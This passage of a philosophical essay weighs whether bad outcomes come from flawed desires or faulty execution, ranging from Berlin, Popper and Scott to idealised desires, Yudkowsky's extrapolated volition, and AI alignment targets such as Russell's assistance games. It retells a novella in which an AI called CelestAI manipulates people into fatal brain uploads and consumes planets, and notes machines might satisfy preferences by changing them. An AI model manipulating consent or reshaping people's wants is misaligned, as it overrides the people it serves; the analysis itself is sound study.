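Bostrom thinks a solved world could still be very good. Its inhabitants could have great pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and take part in traditions and relationships that they cannot delegate. They could also create purposes for themselves, as golfers do when they choose to get a ball into a hole using only clubs, even though carrying it there would be quicker. Golfers don't seem to find this purpose hollow, though a critic might.

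A solved world would also change the argument about immortality, because people could remove the feeling of boredom directly. An immortal could arrange to be fascinated for ever by counting blades of grass. Bostrom distinguishes being bored from leading an uninteresting life, and this change would remove only the boredom. Any remaining objection would no longer concern what the immortal wants.

### One fulfilled wish, two verdicts

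*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a novella published under the name Iceman, is based on the children's television series *My Little Pony*. A games company builds an AI called CelestAI with the objective of satisfying human values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI persuades people to let it scan their brains, which kills their bodies, and to live on as ponies in a simulated world. It designs companions to suit each person, and these companions have minds of their own, so the friendships are more real than any in Nozick's experience machine.

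The residents are happy by their own standards. Outside, CelestAI turns the Earth and then other planets into computer hardware, including planets whose inhabitants do not meet its definition of "human". Iceman wrote the novella as a horror story, yet many readers have said they would like to move in.

These readers agree about what happens in the plot, so a closer reading will not settle their disagreement. Some are horrified by the deaths of the aliens. The programmers would surely have protected the aliens if they had thought of it, and no resident would have noticed the difference, so the deaths look like an ordinary omission. Other readers dislike the way CelestAI gets permission. It is not allowed to upload anyone who refuses, but it scores points for consent and is extremely good at making people agree, so their consent is poor evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

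Even if the aliens were safe and everyone had emigrated after calm reflection, some readers would recoil from a private paradise full of friends made to order, and others would still want to go. The residents' satisfaction would not settle the disagreement, because only one side thinks satisfaction is enough. A reader may also fear becoming someone who would be satisfied there, as a sober man might dread becoming Sidgwick's contented drinker.

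### Ideals that conflict

A wish for a perfect society has to be carried out for many people at once, and the optimiser is usually a state. Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas, argued that no state could succeed. In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) and "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he holds that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all worth having for their own sake, but that they conflict. For example, complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected, and strict justice leaves no room for mercy. No single scale ranks these goods, so every society must give up some of one to have more of another. He thinks a society with all of them in full is incoherent as well as unattainable.

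If Berlin is right, nobody can stipulate that such an ideal is carried out perfectly, so the argument from a bad outcome to a bad desire fails at its third premise. The servant is not at fault either, since no servant could do what the ideal requires. The desires for liberty and equality are each good. The mistake is wanting both without limit, or believing that we can have both without limit. Berlin thought this belief dangerous because someone who expects a final solution to all human problems will consider almost any sacrifice worthwhile.

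A defender of the faulty-execution view can reply that hardly anyone wants unlimited liberty or equality. Most voters would be content with a good deal of each, and a competent government can supply that. Berlin himself recommended compromises of this kind. The reply is less convincing about revolutionaries who turned down compromises.

### Plans for a whole society

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that utopian planning would fail even if the ideal were good. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he describes a planner who tries to rebuild all of society to match a blueprint. This disrupts so many lives that it requires a small group with great power. People are afraid to complain to such rulers, who therefore cannot find out whether their measures are working. The project also takes longer than a lifetime, and if the next generation prefers a different ideal, the first will have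 suffered for nothing. And because there is no scientific way to choose between ideals, those who disagree about the blueprint will end up using force.

Popper recommends "piecemeal" reform, which tackles the worst present evils one at a time. People find it easier to agree that hunger is bad than to agree on what perfect happiness would be, and a government can reverse a small reform that fails. His critics can answer that some evils need sweeping change, and point to slavery in the United States, which ended through a civil war.

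Most of Popper's argument supports the faulty-execution view, since ignorance and fear would spoil a good plan as well as a bad one. It also explains why it is hard to revise the objective along the way, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose for robots, in a dictatorship where subjects can neither see what is happening nor stop it. But Popper thinks some utopians, including Plato, have another motive: they long for a clean canvas on which to paint the perfect city. Someone with that longing sees the people already living there as an obstacle, and more honest reports from the provinces would not change this.

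The American political scientist James Scott studied what happened when states tried to remake nature and society. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) begins with forestry in eighteenth-century Germany. Officials wanted a steady income from timber, so they measured the wood in a forest and ignored everything else. They replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first crop grew very well, partly because it lived off soil that the old forest had built up. The second grew worse, and Scott reports losses of 20 to 30 per cent. Since a spruce takes about 80 years to mature, nobody saw the mistake for roughly a century.

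The foresters wanted timber and ended up with less of it because their measure left out the soil, insects and fungi that the trees depended on. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, and it gives no reason to criticise the desire for timber.

Scott's account of Tanzania is less clear-cut. In the mid-1970s the government moved at least five million people into planned villages, many by force, to bring schools, clinics and modern farming to the countryside. Officials often chose sites close to a road and far from good fields, ignoring what local farmers knew about soil and rain, and harvests suffered. If the aim was a prosperous countryside, the planners pursued it badly.

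Scott thinks many planners also admired straight lines and tidy rows for their own sake, and that states want people to live where officials can count, tax and control them. Officials with those desires got what they wanted, and the farmers suffered for it. Scott's evidence therefore supports the faulty-execution view of the official purpose and the flawed-desire view of some of the people behind it. He adds that simplified plans did the most damage where a confident state was willing to use force and the public was too weak to resist.

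### "A good idea, badly carried out"

The German General Social Survey (ALLBUS) asks people how far they agree that socialism is basically a good idea that was only badly carried out, which is almost word for word the faulty-execution view. Respondents choose one of four answers, from full agreement to no agreement.

In the surveys from 1991 to 2000, around three quarters of eastern Germans agreed at least to some extent, with no clear trend. In the west, agreement rose from about two fifths to about half. So people who had lived under a socialist state were much more likely to say the idea was good.

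Ignorance is unlikely to explain their answers, because they knew about the shortages and the secret police. They may have concluded that neither was part of what socialism promised. But they had grown up with the idea, and people tend to favour what is familiar, as De Brigard's students may have done. Many eastern Germans also lost their jobs after unification in 1990, which could have made a promise of security look better in hindsight.

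The question also leaves "socialism" undefined. One person may agree because she values equality and secure work, and another because he thinks the state should own the factories. Berlin would add that someone who hoped for complete equality without any loss of liberty liked an idea that no government could have carried out well.

People can agree with the statement without wanting another attempt. In March 1990, in East Germany's only free parliamentary election, an alliance that promised rapid unification with the capitalist west won about 48 per cent of the vote. A voter who thought socialism was a good idea could still have supported the alliance if she did not trust anyone to carry socialism out.

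That distrust is a problem for the faulty-execution view. One failed attempt can be blamed on incompetent leaders. But if different leaders in different countries keep failing in similar ways, it becomes more likely that something in the idea leads to bad execution, such as the concentration of power that Popper described. The socialist states of eastern Europe are weaker evidence of this than their number suggests, because most of them copied the Soviet model, often under Soviet pressure, and their shared failures might come from that model or from socialism in general.

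## Whether reflection would repair flawed desires

An eastern German who told an interviewer in 1991 that socialism was a good idea probably had only a few seconds to answer. She might have answered differently if she had known all the relevant facts and thought about them for years. An *idealised desire* is what a person would want if they were fully informed and consistent and had time to reflect. Several philosophers treat idealised desires, rather than actual ones, as the guide to what is good.

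Their position lies between the two views. They accept that people often want bad things, but think those same people's better judgement could correct this. If this is right, a wish-granter should give people what they would have asked for after enough thought.

### Advice from a better-informed self

In "Moral Realism" (1986), the American philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach further. Railton then imagines a second Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, and who makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie depends on what this better-informed Lonnie would want the ordinary one to want, which is plenty of clear fluids.

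Railton asks what the informed self would want *for* the ordinary one because the two have different needs. A Lonnie who knew everything would not need a phrase book, but he would want the ordinary Lonnie to carry one. The philosopher Michael Smith makes the same point with the example of a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands, but he would advise the real player, who is too angry to go near his opponent safely, to leave.

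In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith says that a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made their desires as coherent and unified as possible. The last condition can change what a person wants for its own sake. Someone who wants her own children, her neighbours' children and the children she sees on the news to be safe might come to want all children to be safe, because that general desire makes sense of the others. Smith thinks that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires about what to do in any situation, and that there would be no moral reasons if they did not. Railton, by contrast, allows one person's good to differ from another's.

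All the present desires of Sidgwick's contented drinker favour drinking, but we can still criticise his drinking by appealing to his idealised desires. If he were vividly reminded of what his friends and work used to mean to him, he might want a different life for himself. But he might also be unmoved, and then Railton would have no grounds for saying that drinking was bad for him.

The philosopher David Enoch questions idealisation itself in "Why Idealize?" (2005). People trust a witness who had good light and a clear view because those conditions help the witness see what was really there. If nothing is good or bad apart from what people want, the better-informed self has nothing to see more clearly, and it is hard to explain why his wants should count for more. Railton has an easy answer in Lonnie's case, since Lonnie wanted the milk only to feel better, but the faulty-execution view already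 explains that case. Idealisation is needed for cases where someone wants the wrong thing for its own sake, and the easy answer does not cover those.

### A wish on behalf of humanity

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar procedure to the whole human species. He was asking what an extremely powerful AI should do once its builders had solved the technical problem of giving it a goal. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. A helpful person would not hand over box A and consider the job done. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would want, if he knew better, his *volition*, and proposes that the AI should act on humanity's volition. To work this out, it would predict what people would want if several things were different:

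- *They knew more.* Fred would then ask for box B.
- *They thought faster.* A man planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.
- *They were more like the people they wish they were.* Someone who wishes he were less vindictive would have his vindictive desires reduced.
- *They had grown up further together.* The prediction should include the influence people have on each other, and not imagine everyone reflecting alone in a padded cell.

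The AI would act only where these predictions were reasonably certain and people's wishes agreed. It would also respect people's wishes about which of their own desires should count.

Another example shows how much the third condition matters. Fred decides to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that reads Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is an excuse. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

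Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust a prediction of what a person would want after reflection. *Spread* is how uncertain the prediction is. *Muddle* is how far the person contradicts himself, like someone who would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to the person as he is now. As these increase, the AI should become much more reluctant to start new projects, but only a little more reluctant to prevent things. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant descendants will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

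Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by a tenth of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky imagines a genie that explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred angrily tells it to follow orders. He sees little moral difference between killing someone with such a genie and killing them with a bullet. Bacchus, who granted Midas's wish with regret, would do badly by this standard. Yudkowsky does not think ordinary people should have the same freedom to overrule each other. He thinks a friend should do only what Fred would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting each other and too eager to interfere for someone's own good.

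Yudkowsky described the aim more technically in *What I Think, If Not Why* as combining the "possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". A person reaches reflective equilibrium when their general principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together, so they see no reason to revise either. The plural "equilibria" allows that reflection could lead to more than one result.

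### The order of reflection

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could say how to build one. Yudkowsky admits that different possible future Freds would probably build different AIs. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how patterns develop in a mathematical game. A hunter-gatherer who became that computer scientist might have become something else if he had met different teachers.

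Even a small inconsistency can be resolved in several ways. In an essay on the limits of idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She can lose money by paying for one swap after another until she is back where she started. To become consistent, she has to give up one of the three preferences. If she considers them one at a time and firmly settles the first two, those two determine her ranking and she has to drop the third.

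| Preferences she settles first | Her ranking after reflection |
|---|---|
| New York over San Francisco, San Francisco over Los Angeles | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles, Los Angeles over New York | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| Los Angeles over New York, New York over San Francisco | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

All three rankings are consistent, and each puts a different city first. More information might break the tie, for example if she liked Los Angeles only because she mistakenly thought it was cheap. But if none of her three preferences depends on a mistake, what she wants after reflection depends on where she happened to begin.

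Yudkowsky would have the AI treat such a result as spread and leave the choice to her. That is sensible for holidays, where little depends on the answer, but it would be less satisfying if the three options were ways of treating prisoners.

### Choosing between better selves

Carlsmith also doubts that a "fully informed" person would be recognisable. To know everything relevant, he would need a mind far larger than a human one, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It says the patterns are a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that it cannot explain them any better. It warns Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The being may have seen something precious, or it may have become an alien whose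 tastes should not concern Carlsmith.

The same problem arises with a brain of ordinary size. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him has to decide whether being fully informed includes having read it. He would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel but say afterwards that it had opened his eyes.

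Settling such cases requires a procedure for reflection, and Carlsmith sees a problem with each way of choosing one. The facts alone do not determine whether someone should reflect calmly or passionately, or when a neat principle should outweigh a strong intuition. A person could rely on their present wishes about how to reflect, but these may conflict or be mistaken. The girl whose family taught her that novels are sinful wishes she did not love reading, so a procedure that made her more like the person she wishes she were might remove the love and keep the prejudice. Relying on the wishes she would have after reflection is circular because the procedure would shape those wishes, just as thorough brainwashing would lead a person to approve of it.

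These objections make idealised desires vague, but a vague standard can still be useful. Some people are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person may have. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any of his possible better selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Likewise, Midas would want his bread to stay edible under almost any procedure for idealising his desires. The vagueness matters more for large and permanent choices, such as whether to live in CelestAI's simulated paradise. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot leave such choices entirely to their hypothetical selves, because they must first choose which of those selves to follow.

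### A person who is consistently cruel

Reflection saved Steve only because Fred disapproved of his own hatred. Philosophers have imagined a perfectly consistent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who knows all the facts, wants above all to torture people, and has no wish to be kinder. That knowledge would help him find more victims, much as Socrates feared that knowledge would help Alcibiades kill Pericles.

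Smith can reply that this Caligula is not fully rational, since fully rational people would agree and most of them would not want to torture anyone. But the three conditions do not obviously rule him out. If Smith also required rational people to care about others, he would be building goodwill into the procedure, as Harsanyi did when he excluded malicious preferences.

A more modest reply is that real people are rarely like Caligula. Much cruelty depends on false beliefs, fear or anger, and the person would give it up if these went away. This is plausible for parents who hit a child in a temper and regret it, but less certain for Oedipus, who seems to approve of his own hatred.

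Yudkowsky's proposal has another safeguard. It combines the wishes of all humanity and makes it easier to block a shared wish than to create one. Everyone Caligula threatened would object. But the safeguard works only for those whose wishes count, and the proposal counts only human wishes, so hens have no say of their own. The AI would have little reason to protect animals if people still cared little about them after long reflection.

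### When other people's values look as dangerous as a machine's

Even people who are neither cruel nor indifferent may end up wanting different things after reflection. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith examines an argument that this would make them dangerous to each other. By "atheism" he means, loosely, a refusal to trust anything powerful that one does not control. The argument has five steps:

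1. If a powerful optimiser pursues values that are even slightly wrong, it destroys nearly everything that matters.
2. Something will eventually optimise the future very hard.
3. People's values differ slightly, even after reflection.
4. So if another person's values controlled the future, it would contain almost nothing of worth by my values.
5. My own values change over time, so I cannot safely give control to my future self either.

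The first step is Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. His examples each remove one thing from human values and keep the rest. People who never got bored might repeat the single best experience forever. People who didn't care about reality might all live in experience machines. A future without consciousness could contain every outward sign of success and nobody to enjoy it. Extremal Goodhart, the danger of searching far beyond familiar cases, is a more general reason to expect such results.

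To support the third step, Carlsmith notes that some of his friends approve of repeating a perfect experience for ever, or of living in experience machines. By Yudkowsky's standard, their values would ruin the future. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. They may agree about most things in daily life, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. There are more ordinary differences too, since Bob mainly wants good things for himself and Sally wants them for herself.

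AI safety researchers call a machine that would turn everything into paperclips a "paperclipper". If the argument works, most people are paperclippers by each other's standards. The fifth step also implies that even a documentary, a love affair or a bout of indigestion might change someone's values enough to make them untrustworthy by their own earlier standard.

Carlsmith explores this conclusion without endorsing it. He thinks each assumption behind it is open to question, and that a great many people would do far better with the future than a paperclipper. But he points out that similar assumptions support the usual case for fearing machines, so anyone who relies on them has to explain why they don't also give reason to fear other people.

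The first step depends heavily on what "slightly wrong" means. In the earlier example, a person splits ten units between money and safety and values the result at ln *m* + ln *s*. If someone else chooses the split and gives money 60 per cent of the weight instead of half, she will choose six units of money and four of safety. That is worth 3.18 to the first person, against 3.22 for his own best split, so he loses almost nothing. Someone who gave safety no weight could ruin him. Yudkowsky's examples are like this second case because they leave something out completely.

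The worry remains, because two people could give happiness the same weight but define it slightly differently. An optimiser could then look for states that only one of them would recognise as happiness. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians dividing into sects, each of which wants to fill the universe with its own version of ideal pleasure.

One reply is that people would converge on the same values after enough reflection, because they have similar bodies, brains and upbringings. Perhaps Carlsmith's friends who favour experience machines would come to agree with Yudkowsky, or he with them. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. It is an empirical claim, but nobody can test it by watching people reflect for a thousand years.

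Another reply is that many desires can be satisfied with limited resources. Suppose everyone wants plenty of good food and doesn't care whether anyone else eats. Each of them would make a terrible dictator, but they could all accept a machine that fed everyone, because each only needs their own values to be included. This reply works for food, but not for the desire to be richer than everybody else or to fill the universe with a particular kind of pleasure. Carlsmith adds that if modest desires make people safe, developers might try to give machines modest desires too.

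People also care about whether others get what they want. A mother who hates football may still want her son to have a good season. If her values determined the future, it would include football, because she wants him to have what he enjoys. This weakens the fourth step, which treats people's values as separate and bound to diverge, but how far depends on how much people care about strangers and whether they would still care after gaining enormous power. The evidence from cheap eggs gives reason to doubt that people care much about those outside their family.

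A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay gave another reason for suspicion. If sharing the world with powerful beings whose values differ from mine were bad for me, then population growth would be bad for me too, and I should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. The reader doubts this. The comparison is useful for thinking about daily life, where people trade and obey laws, but the argument is about someone with complete control. Carlsmith says that people live together partly by making sure nobody has such control, so they never have to find out what their neighbours would do with it.

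Even if every step of the argument were sound, it would not support the flawed-desire view. In the argument, "slightly wrong" means "slightly different from mine", and everyone else can say the same about my desires. The argument would show that people's desires are dangerous to each other, not that anyone's desires are bad by a standard people share.

### What evolution may have done to human values

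Some philosophers try to discredit certain values by explaining where they came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the method with a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection like the pill:

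1. Natural selection strongly influenced some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection does not track which values are correct.
3. So we are not justified in holding those values.

Local debunking arguments target only particular values. Dale and Saad mention attempts to debunk egoism, the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and the habit of favouring our own species. If these succeed, they support the flawed-desire view in some familiar cases. Theseus's belief that a guilty son ought to die may come more from the usefulness of revenge to our ancestors than from any insight into justice. People's indifference to hens may have a similar origin.

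Global versions of the argument apply to all moral values, so nobody can use them to correct the bad ones, since the values they would rely on are suspect too. An engineer who accepted such an argument would have no reason to build any particular human values into an AI. Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial and say that some critics reject them because similar reasoning would discredit too many other beliefs. Dale and Saad still think developers should prepare for them, partly because an AI might find one convincing and change its values, even if the argument is unsound.

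It can be hard to limit a debunking argument to particular desires. Natural selection presumably produced parental love as well as the desire for revenge, and few people would stop trusting that love after learning its origin. A critic who debunks only the desire for revenge therefore needs a reason other than its origin. The usual suggestion is that careful reasoning supports some values regardless of where they came from, but philosophers disagree about which ones.

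The comparison with the pill also works better for beliefs than for desires. A belief about baobab trees is meant to be true, so it matters whether its cause was connected to the truth. A craving for milk is not true or false, so Heathwood's insomniac could learn that advertising caused his desire and reasonably keep it. An evolutionary explanation can discredit what people want for its own sake only if people can be right or wrong about what to want.

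### Hume's finger and Parfit's Tuesdays

The philosopher David Hume thought that reason cannot condemn what people want for its own sake. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he says that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He argues that a desire can be unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief, such as a belief in something that doesn't exist or in a means that will not work. Even then, he says, only the belief is strictly unreasonable.

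Hume thought that some desires were unacceptable. He thought that people disapprove of cruelty because they sympathise with its victims, and that this disapproval is the source of morality. If a man let the world be destroyed to save his finger, Hume would have condemned him as heartless but would not have accused him of reasoning badly.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man whose desires seem irrational although he has made no factual mistake. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those on a future Tuesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone would. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

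Like Parfit's man, the dentist's patient gives too little weight to a pain he knows is coming, though his case is less extreme. But the patient will regret staying away when the pain arrives, and his other desires count against his choice. Parfit's man is harder to criticise in that way, because before and after each Tuesday he is glad to have avoided the pain on Wednesday.

Parfit later used a similar case against the view that a person's reasons depend only on their present desires. As T. R. Edward sets out the argument, someone who does not care about future agony still has a reason to avoid it. If reasons depended only on present desires, this person would have no such reason, so the view is false. A follower of Hume will deny that the person has this reason, or say that the agony will give them one when it arrives and they want it to stop. Parfit's supporters think it would be very odd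 to have no reason to prevent the agony until then.

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, replied in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that the man seems irrational only because people have not imagined him in enough detail. Richard Chappell's "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) describes her two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so he arranges the operation on Monday and tries desperately to escape it on Tuesday. It is almost as if a different person takes over his body once a week, and his cruelty to that person may be what seems wrong.

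In the other, he remains indifferent on Tuesdays too. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that his species has an unusual evolutionary history. Each Tuesday he becomes detached from pain, somewhat like a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. He feels the operation but does not suffer from it as he would on Wednesday, so his choice now seems quite sensible.

Chappell answers that Indy is no longer indifferent to Tuesdays as such, because his pain is different on that day. A proper test would remove that difference. Suppose a machine can make Indy suffer intensely on Tuesday while making him believe it is Wednesday, so that his detachment does not protect him. He must choose between this and moderate suffering on the real Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday's suffering after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

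Chappell's test is good, and it shows that Street has made the man seem sensible partly by changing what he is indifferent to. But it ultimately appeals to intuition, which Street can resist. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* that people who believe in value independent of anyone's attitudes cannot explain how it relates to evolution's influence on what we value. If evolution had nothing to do with the independent truth, our values could match it only by a remarkable coincidence. If evolution led us towards the truth, that would need an explanation, and biologists can explain our values well enough by their usefulness for survival. On her account, our horror of pain shows what matters to creatures like us, and a consistent creature that valued something else need not be making a mistake.

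Street compares believing that our values match an independent truth to believing that one holds the winning ticket in a huge lottery. Chappell objects that every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, but we don't have to think that "suffering is good" is as likely to be true as "suffering is bad". The objection is fair, but it relies on judgements that Street thinks evolution explains. Neither can prove the other wrong without assuming something the other rejects.

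### The flawed-desire view on each side

If Hume and Street are right, a critic who calls a desire flawed must say whose standard it fails. The desire may conflict with the person's other desires, as the unwilling addict's craving does, or it may be one the person would give up after reflection, like Fred's wish to kill Steve. A consistent Caligula's desires fail neither test. His victims can still hate what he wants, call it evil and stop him, and the rest of us can help them. But on their view, nobody can say that Caligula has overlooked something that ought to persuade him.

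Many people find that hard to accept. Carlsmith finds this kind of view fairly plausible, but discusses their discomfort in *Subjectivism and moral authority*. Morality seems to have an authority over Caligula that does not depend on what he or anyone else cares about, and it is not clear that such a view can explain that authority.

If Parfit is right, a desire can be bad even if the person would keep it after endless reflection. This allows a much stronger flawed-desire view, because an outcome could be bad even if nobody disapproved of it. An AI might work out perfectly what all of humanity would want after reflection, and those desires might still be bad. But the critics who judge them bad could also be wrong, and they would need a reason to trust their own judgements that holds up even if evolution shaped those judgements.

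Reflection is useful on both accounts. For Parfit it helps a person find out what is worth wanting, and for Street it is how they work out what their own values imply. Both could agree with Artemis that Theseus should have waited for proof before he cursed his son. But if Oedipus had waited, learned everything there was to know, and still wanted his sons dead, they would disagree about whether his desire was flawed.

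## What a system should aim at if desires may be flawed

Anyone who builds a system to serve Oedipus has to decide what it will do when he asks for his sons' deaths, even if philosophers never agree on whether that desire is flawed. If people's desires are sound and the problem is conveying them, the system should ask more questions, move slowly and avoid doing anything it cannot undo. If some desires are bad, it has to refuse some requests, however clearly people make them.

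These remedies can work against each other. A system that better understood what people meant would have kept Midas's bread from turning to gold, but it would not have saved Oedipus's sons, because Oedipus meant his curse. A system that refuses anything doubtful will frustrate many people who wanted something reasonable.

### Six possible targets

Gabriel lists six things that an AI system could aim to follow. Each would let a different flaw through.

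| Target | What the system does | Flaw it would pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person says | Careless wording, as with Midas |
| Intentions | What the person means | False beliefs and malice, as with Theseus and Oedipus |
| Acted-on preferences | What the person's choices suggest they want | Cravings, and low expectations learned from hardship |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Cruelty that survives full information |
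| Interests | What is best for the person | Benefits that come at other people's expense |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | The prejudices of whoever defines it |

The later targets avoid some of the earlier flaws, but they are harder to observe. Even acted-on preferences reveal only how people choose in situations they actually face, so they reveal little about emergencies. Working out informed preferences requires somebody to correct people's choices, and those choices do not show how to correct them. A system that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves. But stealing may be in a thief's interest, and a society may have an interest in punishing an innocent scapegoat to prevent violence. Somebody also has to decide whether animals and people not yet born have interests that count.

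Gabriel prefers values, partly because a moral principle can combine several of the other targets. One example he gives is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they wish unless they would harm someone else. An assistant that followed this principle could accept instructions from Midas but refuse them from Oedipus.

People disagree about moral principles, though, and Gabriel doubts that anyone who discovered the true principles could convince everybody else. Building them into powerful machines without that agreement could become a form of domination. He therefore considers three fair ways of choosing principles. Developers could start from human rights, which people in many traditions already support for different reasons. They could ask what principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society, or they could rely on voting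 and public discussion.

A vote adopts whatever most voters want. Choosing rules without knowing one's place in society is a stricter test, because someone who might turn out to be Polyneices has a good reason to forbid fathers from having their sons killed. Gabriel also says that designers may have to build in limits against oppressive practices, even practices that most of a society supports, which is the remedy that the flawed-desire view recommends.

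### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell's proposal is the best-known version of the other remedy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people should stop giving machines fixed objectives, since they can hardly ever specify them fully. He suggests three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
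2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Researchers study such machines with models called assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the standard version, in which a human and a robot score outcomes the same way, but only the human knows the scores. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to the human.

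Suppose a household robot finds a box of old letters and must decide whether to burn them. If the owner wants them gone, burning them is worth 10 to him. If he treasures them, burning them is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can also ask the owner and burn the letters only if he says yes.

| Chance that he wants them gone | Average value of burning them at once | Average value of asking |
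|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

If asking has no drawbacks and the owner knows what he wants, a robot that is even slightly uncertain about his wishes does better by asking. For a similar reason, it has no incentive to stop him from switching it off, since he would do so only if he disliked what it was about to do. The Outcome Pump steered away from futures in which someone pressed the regret button, whereas a machine of Russell's kind would treat the button as useful information. Russell adds that such a machine will generally avoid changing things when it is uncertain of their value to people, so it would have left Midas's bread alone until it found out whether he wanted to eat it.

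The proposal therefore repairs the omissions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, provided that the robot learns well. Learning from behaviour is also risky, because people's clicks may express a passing impulse. Russell complains that social media algorithms manipulate people into clicking more predictably, and he lists changing preferences among the open problems. A machine that had to satisfy people's preferences might do so more easily by changing them. Kanwal and Tran think developers should therefore check whether a system satisfies people and also limit how far it influences what they come to want.

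Uncertainty does not help when the robot learns a preference correctly and the preference is bad. Suppose the letters belong to the owner's sister, and he wants them burned because he hates her. The numbers in the table stay the same because they measure only what he wants. The robot asks him, he says yes, and it burns them. Its caution delays the harm while it is unsure, and being asked may make him reconsider, but it has less reason to ask as it learns more about him.

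A machine that served both of them would have to count the sister's preferences too. Russell calls this the problem of social aggregation. His three principles do not solve it, and he says it is still open. He includes "the preferences of evil individuals" among its difficulties, citing Harsanyi.

Russell suggests part of an answer in a reply to Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, who published it in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell denies that he wants to put anyone's values into machines. He means preferences of every kind, from the trivial to the momentous, and says he just wants to make sure the machines "give me the right pizza" and do not accidentally destroy humanity. But he says that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life outweighs the belief every time.

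Adding up preferences would not guarantee this, because enough believers could outweigh the victim, as the spectators outweighed the prisoner. Protecting the victim every time requires a limit that holds whatever the total is. Russell could say that nearly everyone prefers to live under such a limit, which is probably true, but the protection would then last only as long as that preference did.

### Treating preferences as evidence

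Russell makes preferences the machine's goal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this treats preferences as basic when people form them from their values and reasons. A nurse may turn down a better-paid job because she values her patients and her evenings at home. Her preference is the result of weighing these against the pay. A machine that recorded only the preference would have no basis for choosing what to do when her circumstances changed.

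The usual theory of rational choice describes how to pursue preferences consistently, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it cannot determine which preferences are acceptable. Someone as cruel as Caligula would satisfy the theory if he pursued his preferences consistently.

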